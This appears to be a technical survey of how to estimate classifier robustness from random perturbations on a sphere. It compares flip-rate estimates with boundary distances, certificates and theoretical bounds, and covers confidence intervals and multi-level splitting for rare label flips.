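# Monte Carlo estimates of adversarial robustness from random perturbations on a sphere, and their gap to theoretical bounds

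## The flip rate, the distance to the boundary and the kinds of bound

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. It is robust at an input if small changes to that input do not change the label. One way to measure robustness is to estimate the probability that random noise changes the label, by adding noise to the input many times and counting how often the label changes. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Another way is to prove a bound on the size of the smallest change that could alter the label if someone chose it deliberately. The two measures can differ greatly. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that image networks that tolerate random noise well can change their label under perturbations that a person hardly notices. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard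 (2015) offered what they believed to be the first theoretical treatment of this discrepancy, and most of the definitions below are theirs in different notation.

An input made of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, is a point x in d-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest one. In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the d numbers plus a constant. In a polynomial classifier of degree D, each score is a polynomial of degree D in those numbers, and a deep network computes the scores through many stacked layers of simple functions. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. A perturbation is a vector v added to x, and its length ‖v‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

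Three quantities describe what perturbations do at x:

- The flip rate p(x, r) is the probability that a perturbation drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius r around x changes the predicted label.
- The boundary distance Δ(x) is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label of x.
- The noise radius R_q(x) is the largest radius r at which p(x, r) ≤ q, where q is a flip rate one is willing to tolerate, for example 1%.

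Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard write Δ_adv for the boundary distance and Δ_unif,ε for the noise radius, where ε is the tolerated rate q. A point exactly on the boundary needs a convention, because labels tie there. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) count such a point as flipped in *Robustness of classifiers*, which covers classifiers with any number of labels. With that convention, Δ(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

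### A picture in two dimensions

In two dimensions, suppose the decision boundary is a straight line at a boundary distance of 1 cm from x. The perturbation that attains this distance runs perpendicular to the line. A circle of radius r around x stays on one side of the line while r is below 1 cm, so the flip rate is zero. Beyond 1 cm, the line cuts off an arc, and the flip rate is the arc's share of the circumference. At r = 2 cm the arc spans 120 degrees, so the flip rate p(x, r) is one third. In d dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere, the line becomes a flat surface of dimension d − 1, and the arc becomes a spherical cap, the part of the sphere that the flat surface cuts off.

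For q = 1%, the noise radius in this picture is 1.0005 cm, barely more than the boundary distance. The two are this close only in low dimensions. For linear classifiers, the ratio of the noise radius to the boundary distance grows like the square root of the dimension d.

Now suppose the boundary is not straight, and the only region with a different label is a disc of radius 0.1 cm centred 1 cm from x. The boundary distance is then 0.9 cm. The flip rate rises to about 3% at a radius near 1 cm and falls to zero at 1.1 cm. It is zero on every larger circle, so the largest radius with a flip rate of at most 1% is infinite.

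The definition of the noise radius has changed on this point. The journal version, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2017), uses the smallest radius at which the flip rate reaches q, while the 2015 text uses the largest radius at which it stays within q. The two definitions agree for a straight boundary and a q between 0 and one half. For the small disc and q = 1%, the journal definition gives 0.905 cm and the 2015 definition gives infinity. At q = 5% both are infinite, because the flip rate never reaches 5%. The problem also arises in practice. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard left support vector machines with a radial kernel out of their noise measurements because these often give one class only "small pockets" of the input space. R_q(x) here uses the 2015 definition, which needs care wherever the flip rate can fall as the radius grows.

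### What a sample can prove

The flip rate is zero at every radius below Δ(x), so it is within any tolerance q. The noise radius R_q(x) is therefore an upper bound on the boundary distance Δ(x), though possibly a very poor one.

A single observed flip proves an upper bound on Δ(x). If x + v has a different label from x and ‖v‖ = r, then Δ(x) ≤ r with certainty. A run of draws without a flip supports only a statistical claim about the flip rate at that radius. However long the run, it gives no lower bound on Δ(x), because a thin label-changing region can always lie between the sampled directions. Even knowing that the flip rate at some radius is exactly zero would not give a lower bound. In the small disc example, the flip rate at 2 cm is zero, but the boundary is 0.9 cm away.

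In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens with real networks. They trained networks to tell pairs of image classes apart and ran a gradient-based search for a small label-changing perturbation of each image. Where the search succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of lengths up to 2, 5 and 10 times the length it had found. (They drew from the solid ball rather than its surface, which matters little because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near the surface.) On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with d = 3,072, the median share of vulnerable test images that at least one draw caused the network to misclassify, taken over the pairs of classes, was 0.17% at twice the known length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. A tester sampling at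 twice the known length would therefore have failed to detect the vulnerability in more than 99.8% of these images. On ImageNet photographs, with about 150,000 dimensions, the share at ten times the known length was 2.5% for one standard network and 1.4% for another.

The search in that experiment is an attack, an optimisation that looks for a small label-changing perturbation. Like an observed flip, its result is an upper bound on Δ(x), usually a much tighter one. It may not equal Δ(x), because the problem has no closed-form solution for a general classifier and the search can return a perturbation longer than the shortest. The gap between a bound and the true value, expressed as a factor or a difference, is the bound's slack. An attack's slack can be measured directly on networks small enough for exact verification. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) did this and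 found that one widely used attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the optimal distance.

### Certificates, limits and tubes

Theory gives three more kinds of bound. They bound different quantities, some from above and some from below, so a loose bound misleads the reader in a different direction in each case. The first row of the table lists the attack for comparison.

| Statement | Quantity bounded | Side | What slack does |
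|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Δ(x) at one input | Upper | Makes the input look more robust than it is |
| Certificate | Δ(x) at one input | Lower | Makes the input look less robust than it is |
| Limit on robustness | Δ(x), often averaged, for a whole class of classifiers | Upper | Leaves room for robustness that no classifier in the class attains |
| Tube bound | Probability that a random input lies near the boundary | Upper | Makes more inputs look vulnerable than are |

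A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated radius changes the label. *CNN-Cert* (2018) gives the usual formal definition, in which this radius is below the true minimum distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The true minimum would be the best certificate, but computing it is intractable in general for the common ReLU networks, which replace negative values by zero inside each layer. Approximating it is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons when perturbations are measured by the sum of their absolute entries. Fast methods must therefore leave some gap between the certified radius and the true minimum, at least on the worst networks.

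An attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports both bounds for ten images of handwritten digits, measuring a perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. That ratio is the product of two factors, the attack's bound divided by the true distance and the true distance divided by the certified bound, and neither factor can be calculated from the two bounds alone. If the attack was about as good as the one checked by exact verification, most of the gap is due to the certificate, but this is a guess because that check used different networks and a different attack.

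A limit on robustness is a theorem that no classifier in a given family can have a boundary distance above some value. The theorem has to take accuracy into account, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite boundary distance but is useless. For linear classifiers with no constant term and equally frequent classes, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the average boundary distance is at most half the distance between the two class means, plus a term proportional to the error rate. If the means are close together, every accurate linear classifier of this kind has a small average boundary distance, however it is trained. A large limit does not guarantee robustness, because a classifier's boundary can still pass very close to the data.

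The third kind of theorem concerns the tube, the set of inputs within a given distance of the decision boundary. In the picture with the straight line, the tube is a strip centred on the line. Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a random point, uniform in a ball or Gaussian, falls into the tube of a network with smooth activations such as the sigmoid. For a fixed network architecture, their bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the tube when the tube is thin. The proof loosens the bound in two steps. It replaces the decision boundary with the larger set where any two scores tie, including scores that are not the highest, and it adds up the probabilities for all pairs of labels as if the tubes never overlapped. A bigger problem is the constant, which for a general sigmoid network with h hidden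 units contains the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2). This factor is already about 3.5 × 10¹³ for ten units, and a bound on a probability is useless once it exceeds 1. For a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are rational, they replace this factor with a polynomial in h. Whether that probability bound is sharp remains open.

A tube probability and a flip rate measure different events, though they are easy to confuse because both can use a ball of random points centred on a given x. A point is in the tube if it is near the boundary, on either side. It is a flip if its label differs from that of x, however far beyond the boundary it lies, so neither event implies the other.

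### Changed labels, wrong labels and averages

p(x, r), Δ(x) and R_q(x) measure the stability of a classifier's prediction without reference to the correct label, so they can indicate high robustness at a point the classifier gets wrong. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) separate three conditions that the literature uses for a successful perturbation from x to x′: the prediction at x′ differs from the prediction at x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of x′. The three conditions are equivalent if the classifier is right at x and the true label does not change nearby. The assumption about the true label is fair for imperceptible changes to photographs.

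When the assumption fails, the distance to an error and the distance to the boundary can differ by any amount. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so its distance to an error is infinite, but its boundary distance may still be small because the true label also changes at the boundary. The distance to an error can also be the smaller of the two. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of bits that output "yes" only if every bit in some chosen set equals 1. On a random string, about half of the chosen bits are 0, and changing a "no" into a "yes" requires flipping all of them, so a learned rule with many chosen bits looks very robust by the changed-label measure. If the true rule has only a few chosen bits, far fewer flips can make the learned rule wrong.

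Attack papers often define distance using the true label. For example, the minimum-norm attack in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) searches for the smallest perturbation that gives a valid input with a prediction different from the true label. An input that the classifier already gets wrong then has distance zero, even though Δ(x) is positive. On correctly classified inputs, the validity condition can only make the shortest perturbation longer, so the attack's result is still an upper bound on Δ(x).

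Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard define the robustness of a classifier as the mean of Δ(x) over the data distribution, and most of their theorems concern that mean. It differs from the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest distance over the training points. An upper bound on the mean constrains single inputs only loosely. If the mean is at most 1, up to a third of the inputs may still have a boundary distance of 3 or more. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) similarly distinguishes the probability that noise leaves the label of one input unchanged from the average of that probability over the whole distribution. The average flip rate can be low even if noise flips the labels of a few inputs half the time.

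### Where a gap can come from

A sampled estimate and a theoretical bound can disagree for three reasons. The first is sampling error, the difference between the share of flips in a finite number of draws and the true flip rate, which more draws reduce. The second is slack in the bound, which only a better proof or a better attack can reduce. The third is that the two numbers measure different things, in which case the gap would remain even with infinitely many draws and a perfect proof. This happens easily because people ask several questions under the name of robustness. Zhao lists them: whether a label-changing perturbation exists within a given radius, what the largest radius without one is, which perturbation does the most damage to the classifier's score, and what proportion of perturbations change the label. The flip rate is the answer to the last question, and the boundary distance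 is the answer to the second. Methods that use random noise can also address different questions. Randomized smoothing, for example, draws thousands of noise samples but outputs a certified radius rather than a flip rate.

A measurement by Fawzi and colleagues shows how to separate the sources of the gap. For a linear classifier separating handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1, their attack found an average distance to the boundary of 0.08, while the estimated noise radius at q = 1% averaged 0.97. They used 500 draws per radius, which at a true flip rate of 1% should give five flips, plus or minus about two. Each estimated radius is therefore somewhat rough, but the error is far too small to explain a factor of twelve. Error in the attack can't explain it either, because an attack can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. The true average distance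 is 0.08 or less, so correcting it would only widen the gap. The remaining source is that random perturbations land away from the nearest point of the boundary.

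## Sampling perturbations on a sphere and counting label flips

The noise radius in that example came from counting label flips at one radius after another. To estimate the flip rate p(x, r) at a single radius, a tester takes these steps:

1. Record the label that the classifier predicts at x.
2. Draw d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and collect them in a vector g.
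3. Divide g by its length and multiply by r. The result, v = r·g/‖g‖, has length exactly r.
4. Classify x + v and note whether the label differs from the one at x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh numbers until there are N draws. If k of them flipped the label, the estimate of p(x, r) is k/N.

The tester needs only the predicted labels and no access to the classifier's internals.

Steps 2 and 3 make every direction equally likely because the probability density of g, which is proportional to exp(−‖g‖²/2), depends only on the length of g. If the d numbers were instead drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, g would be a random point in a cube and would point towards the corners too often. Even in two dimensions, the diagonals would be twice as likely as the axes. With images, some pixels of x + v can fall outside the valid range, and clipping them back shortens the perturbation, so the draws no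 longer lie on the sphere.

### Sphere, ball and Gaussian noise

Many papers draw perturbations from the solid ball of radius r, or use Gaussian noise and skip the division in step 3. Both keep the directions uniform and change only the lengths. For the ball, the length is r·U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. In two dimensions half of the draws are shorter than 0.71r, but for a handwritten digit with d = 784 half are longer than 0.999r. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length close to σ√d, with a spread of about 0.7σ in any dimension. Setting σ = r/√d therefore gives lengths within about 2.5% of r for d = 784 and about 1.3% for the colour photographs with d = 3,072.

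The flip rate for ball or Gaussian noise is an average of p(x, s) over the radii s that the noise reaches. In high dimension these radii concentrate near r, so the sphere, ball and Gaussian flip rates nearly agree unless p changes sharply with the radius. However, one rate can be zero when another is not. When r is less than the distance to the boundary, the flip rate on the sphere is exactly zero, but Gaussian noise can still flip the label because it has a small chance of reaching any distance. The ball also includes pockets that lie inside the sphere. In the small-disc example, the flip rate at 2 cm is zero on the circle but 0.25% in the full disc around x. This advantage disappears in high dimension, because a pocket with the same proportions in 784 dimensions takes up about 10⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the ball and no sampler will ever hit it.

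### The precision of the count

The number of flips k follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate k/N is correct on average and has variance p(1 − p)/N. Neither the dimension d nor the size of the network appears in this formula. For small p, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of flips. With five expected flips, it is about 45%.

The textbook 95% interval, k/N plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation to the binomial that is poor when there are few flips. For 0 flips in 500 draws, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the flip rate is known to be exactly zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this approximation. Its lower end is the flip rate at which k or more flips would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer flips would have that probability. *Energy-preserving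 Bayesian model reduction* (2026) gives the lower end as the 2.5% quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1, and the upper end as the 97.5% quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. Standard software computes these quantiles.

For 5 flips in 500 draws, the interval runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, while the textbook formula gives 0.13% to 1.87%. For 0 flips in 500, the lower end is zero by convention and the upper end is 0.74%. If only an upper limit matters, the whole 5% error allowance can go to that side, as in the one-sided bound of *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). This lowers the limit to 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%, so a report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

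The Clopper–Pearson interval covers the true rate with at least the stated probability for every N and every p, but it is somewhat wider than the Wilson interval, another common choice. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) accepts the extra width because the Wilson interval can fall short of its stated coverage near 0 and 1. The same problem can affect flip-rate estimates, since the flip rates of interest are usually near 0.

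Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use the same calculation to test whether the flip rate is at most a tolerated rate q. They compute the probability of seeing k or fewer flips in N draws if the true rate were exactly q, and they accept the input as robust only if this probability is small, for example at most 5%. In their example, with 2 flips in 30 draws and q = 1%, the probability is 0.9967, so the data don't support the claim that the input is robust. No result from 30 draws could support it, because even a run without flips has a probability of 74% when the true rate is 1%. With 500 draws and the same q, the test accepts an input only if there are 0 or 1 flips. Five flips in 500 is an observed rate of exactly 1%, but the probability of five or fewer is 62%, so the result is inconclusive.

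Flip rates that are closer together take more draws to distinguish. By the usual sample-size formula, it takes about 3,100 draws to distinguish a flip rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way, and about 100,000 to distinguish 0.9% from 1%. When the flip rate is far below 1/N, N draws will usually contain no flips, so testers use methods such as multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones.

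All of these intervals require independent draws. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies Clopper–Pearson to the failure rates of learned control policies, meets this condition by redrawing both the starting state and the noise for every trial. Image tests can violate it by pooling repeated draws across images to estimate a population's average flip rate. If a tester makes 500 draws for each of 100 images, and one image flips half the time while the others never flip, the pooled count is 250 flips in 50,000 draws, with an interval of roughly 0.44% to 0.57%. Another 100 images might include no such image, or three, giving an average flip rate of 0 or 1.5%, so the pooled interval describes only the 100 images tested. To estimate the population average, it is better to take one draw from each of many images, because these draws are independent and the binomial interval applies directly.

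### Searching for the noise radius

Fawzi and colleagues estimate the noise radius R_q(x) with a line search. They draw 500 perturbations from the sphere at each candidate radius and look for the largest radius at which at most q = 1% of the perturbations (five) flip the label. They repeat this for every training point and average the results.

The pass rule is noisy. A radius with a true flip rate of 0.5% passes 96% of the time, one with a rate of 1% passes 62% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% still passes 6.5% of the time. The resulting error in R_q depends on how fast the flip rate rises with the radius. For a flat boundary in high dimension, increasing the radius by only about a quarter raises the flip rate from 0.5% to 2%, so the error in R_q is much smaller than the error in the flip rate. If the flip rate rises slowly, the error in R_q can be large.

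Testing many radii makes the effect of noise worse, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose ten radii all have a true flip rate near 2%, and each is tested with fresh draws. The chance that at least one passes is about 49%, and when that happens, a rule that returns the largest passing radius returns one that is too large. A scan that moves outwards and stops at the first failure has the opposite bias. Averaging over thousands of images reduces the scatter but doesn't remove either bias. A tester who wants a guarantee can divide the allowed chance of error by the number of radii tested. This requires few extra draws, since the number needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance shrinks.

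More draws do not help if the flip rate falls as the radius grows. The rate cannot fall if every straight line from x that leaves the region with x's label stays outside it, because a direction that flips the label at one radius then flips it at every larger one. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but deep networks may not. A search by bisection, which halves the range of candidate radii at each step, can then return a badly wrong radius. In the small-disc example, a bisection that starts at 2 cm passes there and never tests the radii near 1 cm, where flips occur. Plotting the estimated flip rate over a grid of radii is a simple safeguard, though it can miss a pocket of flips between two grid points.

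Support vector machines with a radial kernel are an extreme case. Their score is a constant plus a sum of bumps centred on training points. Far from all of these points, only the constant remains, so every input gets the same label. If x already has this label, the flip rate tends to zero as the radius grows, and R_q(x) is infinite for any q above zero. One such input makes the average over the data set infinite. A tester can cap the radius and report the share of inputs that reach the cap, but the average then depends on the cap as well as the classifier.

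### How many draws without a flip are enough

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, use a stricter pass rule together with a theorem on the number of draws. For each perturbed input they compute the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of one other label, and they take the smallest margin in the sample. If it is not negative, no draw has moved the input to the other label. Their theorem covers a sample of size

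N ≥ (2/q)(log(1/δ) + 1),

where δ is the allowed chance of a wrong conclusion and the logarithm is natural. If the smallest margin in such a sample is not negative, then the probability of a flip to that label is at most q, with confidence 1 − δ. For q = 1% and δ = 0.001 the theorem requires 1,582 draws.

A direct argument needs fewer than half as many draws. If the true flip rate were above q, the chance of N draws without a flip would be below (1 − q)^N. This bound is at most 0.001 once N reaches 688.

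The difference comes from slack in the proof. Anderson and Sojoudi treat the smallest margin as the solution of an optimisation problem with one variable and apply the scenario approach, a general theorem from control theory for problems with any number of variables. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains that the factor of 2 in such formulas comes from bounding the tail of the binomial distribution, and its own version of the formula has no added 1 when there is one variable. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a tighter bound that also drops the factor of 2. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) keeps the binomial tail itself, which for one variable is exactly the direct argument.

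| Source of the condition | Draws required, one variable | q = 1%, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Sojoudi | (2/q)(log(1/δ) + 1) | 1,582 |
| *On Repetitive Scenario Design* | (2/q) log(1/δ) | 1,382 |
| *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* | (1/q) log(1/δ) | 691 |
| *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* | log(1/δ) / −log(1 − q) | 688 |

If 1,582 draws produce no label flips, the exact upper limit on the flip rate is 0.44%, tighter than the theorem's 1% at the same confidence.

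Anderson and Sojoudi apply the theorem at each step of a bisection over the radius, with new draws each time, and state confidence 1 − δ for the final radius. But the theorem covers only one radius chosen in advance. With m radii, the chance of a wrong pass can be as high as mδ. Their experiments use δ = 0.00001, so even with twenty steps this chance would be at most 0.0002, which is too small to matter in practice.

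Requiring zero flips makes the certificate much more conservative. To check their radii, Anderson and Sojoudi drew over 48,000 further perturbations around a fixed image of a handwritten digit. At the radii certified for q = 25%, the measured flip rates of five networks were between 0.1% and 0.31%, roughly a hundredth of what the certificate allowed. For q = 25% the theorem requires N = 101 draws, and a radius with a true flip rate of 1% has only a 36% chance of producing no flips in 101 draws. The search therefore settles on a radius where the flip rate is small compared with 1/N, which is far below the true noise radius. An exact binomial test at the same δ would still accept a radius with seven flips in those 101 draws.

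Even so, the certified radii were far larger than those of PROVEN, an earlier method that bounds the flip probability analytically. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and q = 0.1%, sampling certified a radius of 0.569, measured as the largest change to any pixel, compared with 0.0129 for PROVEN. PROVEN first replaces the network's margin with a linear lower bound that holds for every perturbation in the region, then uses that linear bound to bound the flip probability. On linear classifiers, where the replacement is exact, the ratio between the two methods' radii was only about 1.7 for 50 inputs at the same q. The looseness of the linear bound therefore probably explains most of the factor of 44 on the deep network.

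A certification algorithm gave a worst-case radius of 0.0096 for that deep network. Even a perfect proof might not close the gap. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, point out that the worst-case safety level of a network's output is never above the probabilistic one, and that the two are equal when the tolerated failure rate is zero. They can differ at any positive rate.

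### The choice of noise

Sensors and weather do not perturb images in uniformly random directions, though sampling that way is a natural default. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the shortest way to reach it is to brighten the whole image evenly. Noise of length just above Δ(x) that brightens or darkens all pixels together, with equal probability, then flips the label half the time, while noise of the same length in a uniformly random direction almost never does.

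Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured how much the choice of noise distribution matters. They define robustness as the lowest probability of a correct prediction over a family of distributions, rather than the probability under one fixed distribution. All distributions in the family are confined to the same maximum change per colour value. If the family includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation, this equals the worst-case measure. With a narrower family, it lies between the worst case and the result for any single distribution in the family.

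The method approximates the worst distribution by training a mixture of several Gaussians. A small network sets the mixture's parameters. The method then draws a coarse noise pattern, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes it into the permitted range. Nearby pixels therefore tend to change together. The evaluation uses only images that the classifier gets right, so every error is also a flip. For a standard network on CIFAR-10 and a maximum change of 16/255, the average flip rate was 2.8% with uniform noise, 4.7% with Gaussian noise and 4.9% with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The rate was 23.7% with the learned noise, and a strong attack succeeded on every image.

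Even when the same learned mixture was used for all images, it flipped 26.8% of the labels, about ten times as many as uniform noise. Some of this difference may come from the length of the perturbations, because the experiment limits the change per colour value and not the Euclidean norm. Within this limit, uniform noise has a length of about 2.0, and the longest permitted perturbation has a length of 3.5. A comparison on a sphere of fixed radius would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

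The learned flip rate is also below the worst possible rate. A mixture that can adapt to the image can also stay the same for every image, so the worst adaptive mixture must flip at least as many labels as the worst fixed one. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but their adaptive mixture flipped only 15.8%, so the training evidently stopped short of the optimum. Like the result of an attack, their figure shows that some noise distribution flips at least this many labels, and a better search might find one that flips more.

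Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a black box but measure its error instead of counting label flips. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a whole test set, scaled to the spread of each numeric feature, and compute the mean squared error. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Their measure, θ, is the smallest value that this error stays below with 95% probability, and they estimate it by Monte Carlo. They repeat this for noise levels σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and plot θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ.

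The noise level at which this curve reaches 2, where the error has doubled, plays a similar role to the noise radius. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it was about 0.15 with noise on every pixel and 0.46 when each pixel had a one-in-four chance of receiving noise. For a heart disease classifier, the error had not quite doubled even at σ = 1. The heart disease classifier was not necessarily more accurate under noise, because its Brier score without noise was already 0.106, against 0.014 for the digit network. Even after doubling, the digit network's error was only about a quarter of the heart disease classifier's error without noise.

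θ also cannot stand in for a flip rate. The Brier score rises when a network becomes less confident in a correct label, even if no label changes.

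## Estimating flip rates too small to count

Counting flips works only if the sample contains some. With N draws and a flip rate of p, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p draws, or 10¹¹ if the flip rate is one in a billion. Rates this low matter for systems that classify huge numbers of inputs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about a billion a year, so this rate means about one flip per camera per year.

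Plain sampling on this scale is slow. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) needed about an hour for 5 million draws on an image network with roughly 2 million parameters. At that speed, 10¹¹ draws for one image and one radius would take more than two years.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for estimating particle transmission. It needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. For each perturbed input, let s be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. While the label holds, s is negative, and the label flips when s reaches zero. A series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 then splits the flip rate into a product of larger probabilities:

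p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given that s has reached the last level before zero).

The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set the level at the value of s that the best 10% reach, or at zero if that value is positive.
3. Record the share of perturbations at or above the level and discard the rest.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
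5. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, and reject any step that takes s below the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero. The product of the recorded shares is the estimate of p.

Step 5 makes the copies differ from one another again. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to build a Markov chain (a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position) that converges to a chosen distribution. To stay on a sphere of radius r, a step can add a little Gaussian noise to the perturbation and rescale the result to length r.

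For example, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the decision boundary is flat and 5.8 away. Only the noise component towards the boundary matters, and it follows a standard normal distribution, so the true flip rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. In the first round, the best 10% of perturbations move at least 1.28 towards the boundary, which sets the first level. The next levels are at 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20 and 5.61. After the eighth level, 33% of the moved copies lie beyond 5.8, so the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.33 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹.

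If the moved copies were independent, N = 10,000 would give a relative error of about 9%. Plain sampling needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ draws to match that. With 1,000 steps per copy, splitting evaluates the network about 80 million times, which is about 500 times fewer evaluations than plain sampling. The advantage grows as flips become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the flip rate means plain sampling needs ten times as many draws, while splitting needs only one more level.

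More closely spaced levels reduce the error further for the same N. According to *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024), the best variance splitting can achieve is p² log(1/p) divided by the sample size. For a flip rate of one in a billion, a relative error of 10% would take about 2,100 perturbations, a quarter of what 10% levels need. This count excludes the Markov chain steps, which Bousquet warns can dramatically increase the number of evaluations. Webb and colleagues found that levels which kept more than 10% of the sample biased their estimates, apparently because the chains did not move the copies far enough apart.

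### Splitting against plain sampling and formal verification

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It comes with 500 properties, each a requirement on the network's behavior over some range of inputs. The network is small enough for formal verification, which proves whether a property is ever violated, and this had already shown that 172 of the properties have violations and 328 do not. Estimating how often a property is violated is the same problem as estimating how often the label flips around a single image.

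Splitting, with N = 10,000 and 1,000 steps per copy, found violations of all 172 properties that had any and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed the eight properties with the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. The two estimates agreed closely on properties with violation rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where plain sampling is accurate.

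The evidence is weaker for larger networks. Webb and colleagues estimated flip rates for image classifiers under uniform noise that changed each pixel by at most a fixed amount. Their estimates again matched plain sampling wherever flips were common enough to count. Where flips were rarer, they had no independent estimate for comparison and could only check that their own estimates stabilised as the chains got longer. Handwritten digits needed 250 steps per copy for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. The colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have four times as many dimensions, needed more.

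A nonzero result from splitting proves that flips exist, because it always comes with actual perturbations that flip the label. If no perturbation flips the label, the levels keep rising without reaching zero, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report zero, so a result of zero does not prove that no flips exist. In one experiment the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

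The digit classifier in that experiment was trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 50 test images, the typical flip rate for changes of up to 0.2 fell as training went on. For changes of up to 0.3, it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data, which a certificate for changes of up to 0.1 would not have revealed.

### Replacing one perturbation at a time

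Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, discard only the perturbation with the lowest s in each round and replace it with a moved copy of a survivor. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If every replacement is an independent draw from above the current level, the number of rounds until all N perturbations flip the label is Poisson with mean N log(1/p), so the error has a known distribution for any N, even N = 2.

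Tit and colleagues use this result to test whether the flip rate is below a critical rate. They run a fixed number of rounds and accept the input if the lowest s is still negative. With N = 2, a critical rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% chance of wrongly accepting an input at that rate, the test takes 64 rounds, or about 2,600 network evaluations at 40 steps per replacement. Plain sampling would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ draws without a flip to reach the same conclusion.

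With only two perturbations (N = 2), the test is very conservative. An input has an even chance of passing only if its flip rate is about 10⁻¹⁴, ten thousand times below the critical rate. Using 20 perturbations raises that flip rate to about 10⁻¹¹ but takes 512 rounds. The method also estimates p poorly when N = 2. Each round halves the estimate, and a typical run at a flip rate of 10⁻¹⁰ lasts about 46 rounds, giving an estimate of about 10⁻¹⁴, thousands of times too low. The rounds must run one after another, so they use graphics processors inefficiently.

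The error guarantee depends on the replacements being independent. Tit and colleagues prove that the rounds approach the required distribution exponentially fast as the number of steps per replacement grows, under a condition on how widely the steps range. But the proof does not show that 40 steps are enough for a particular network.

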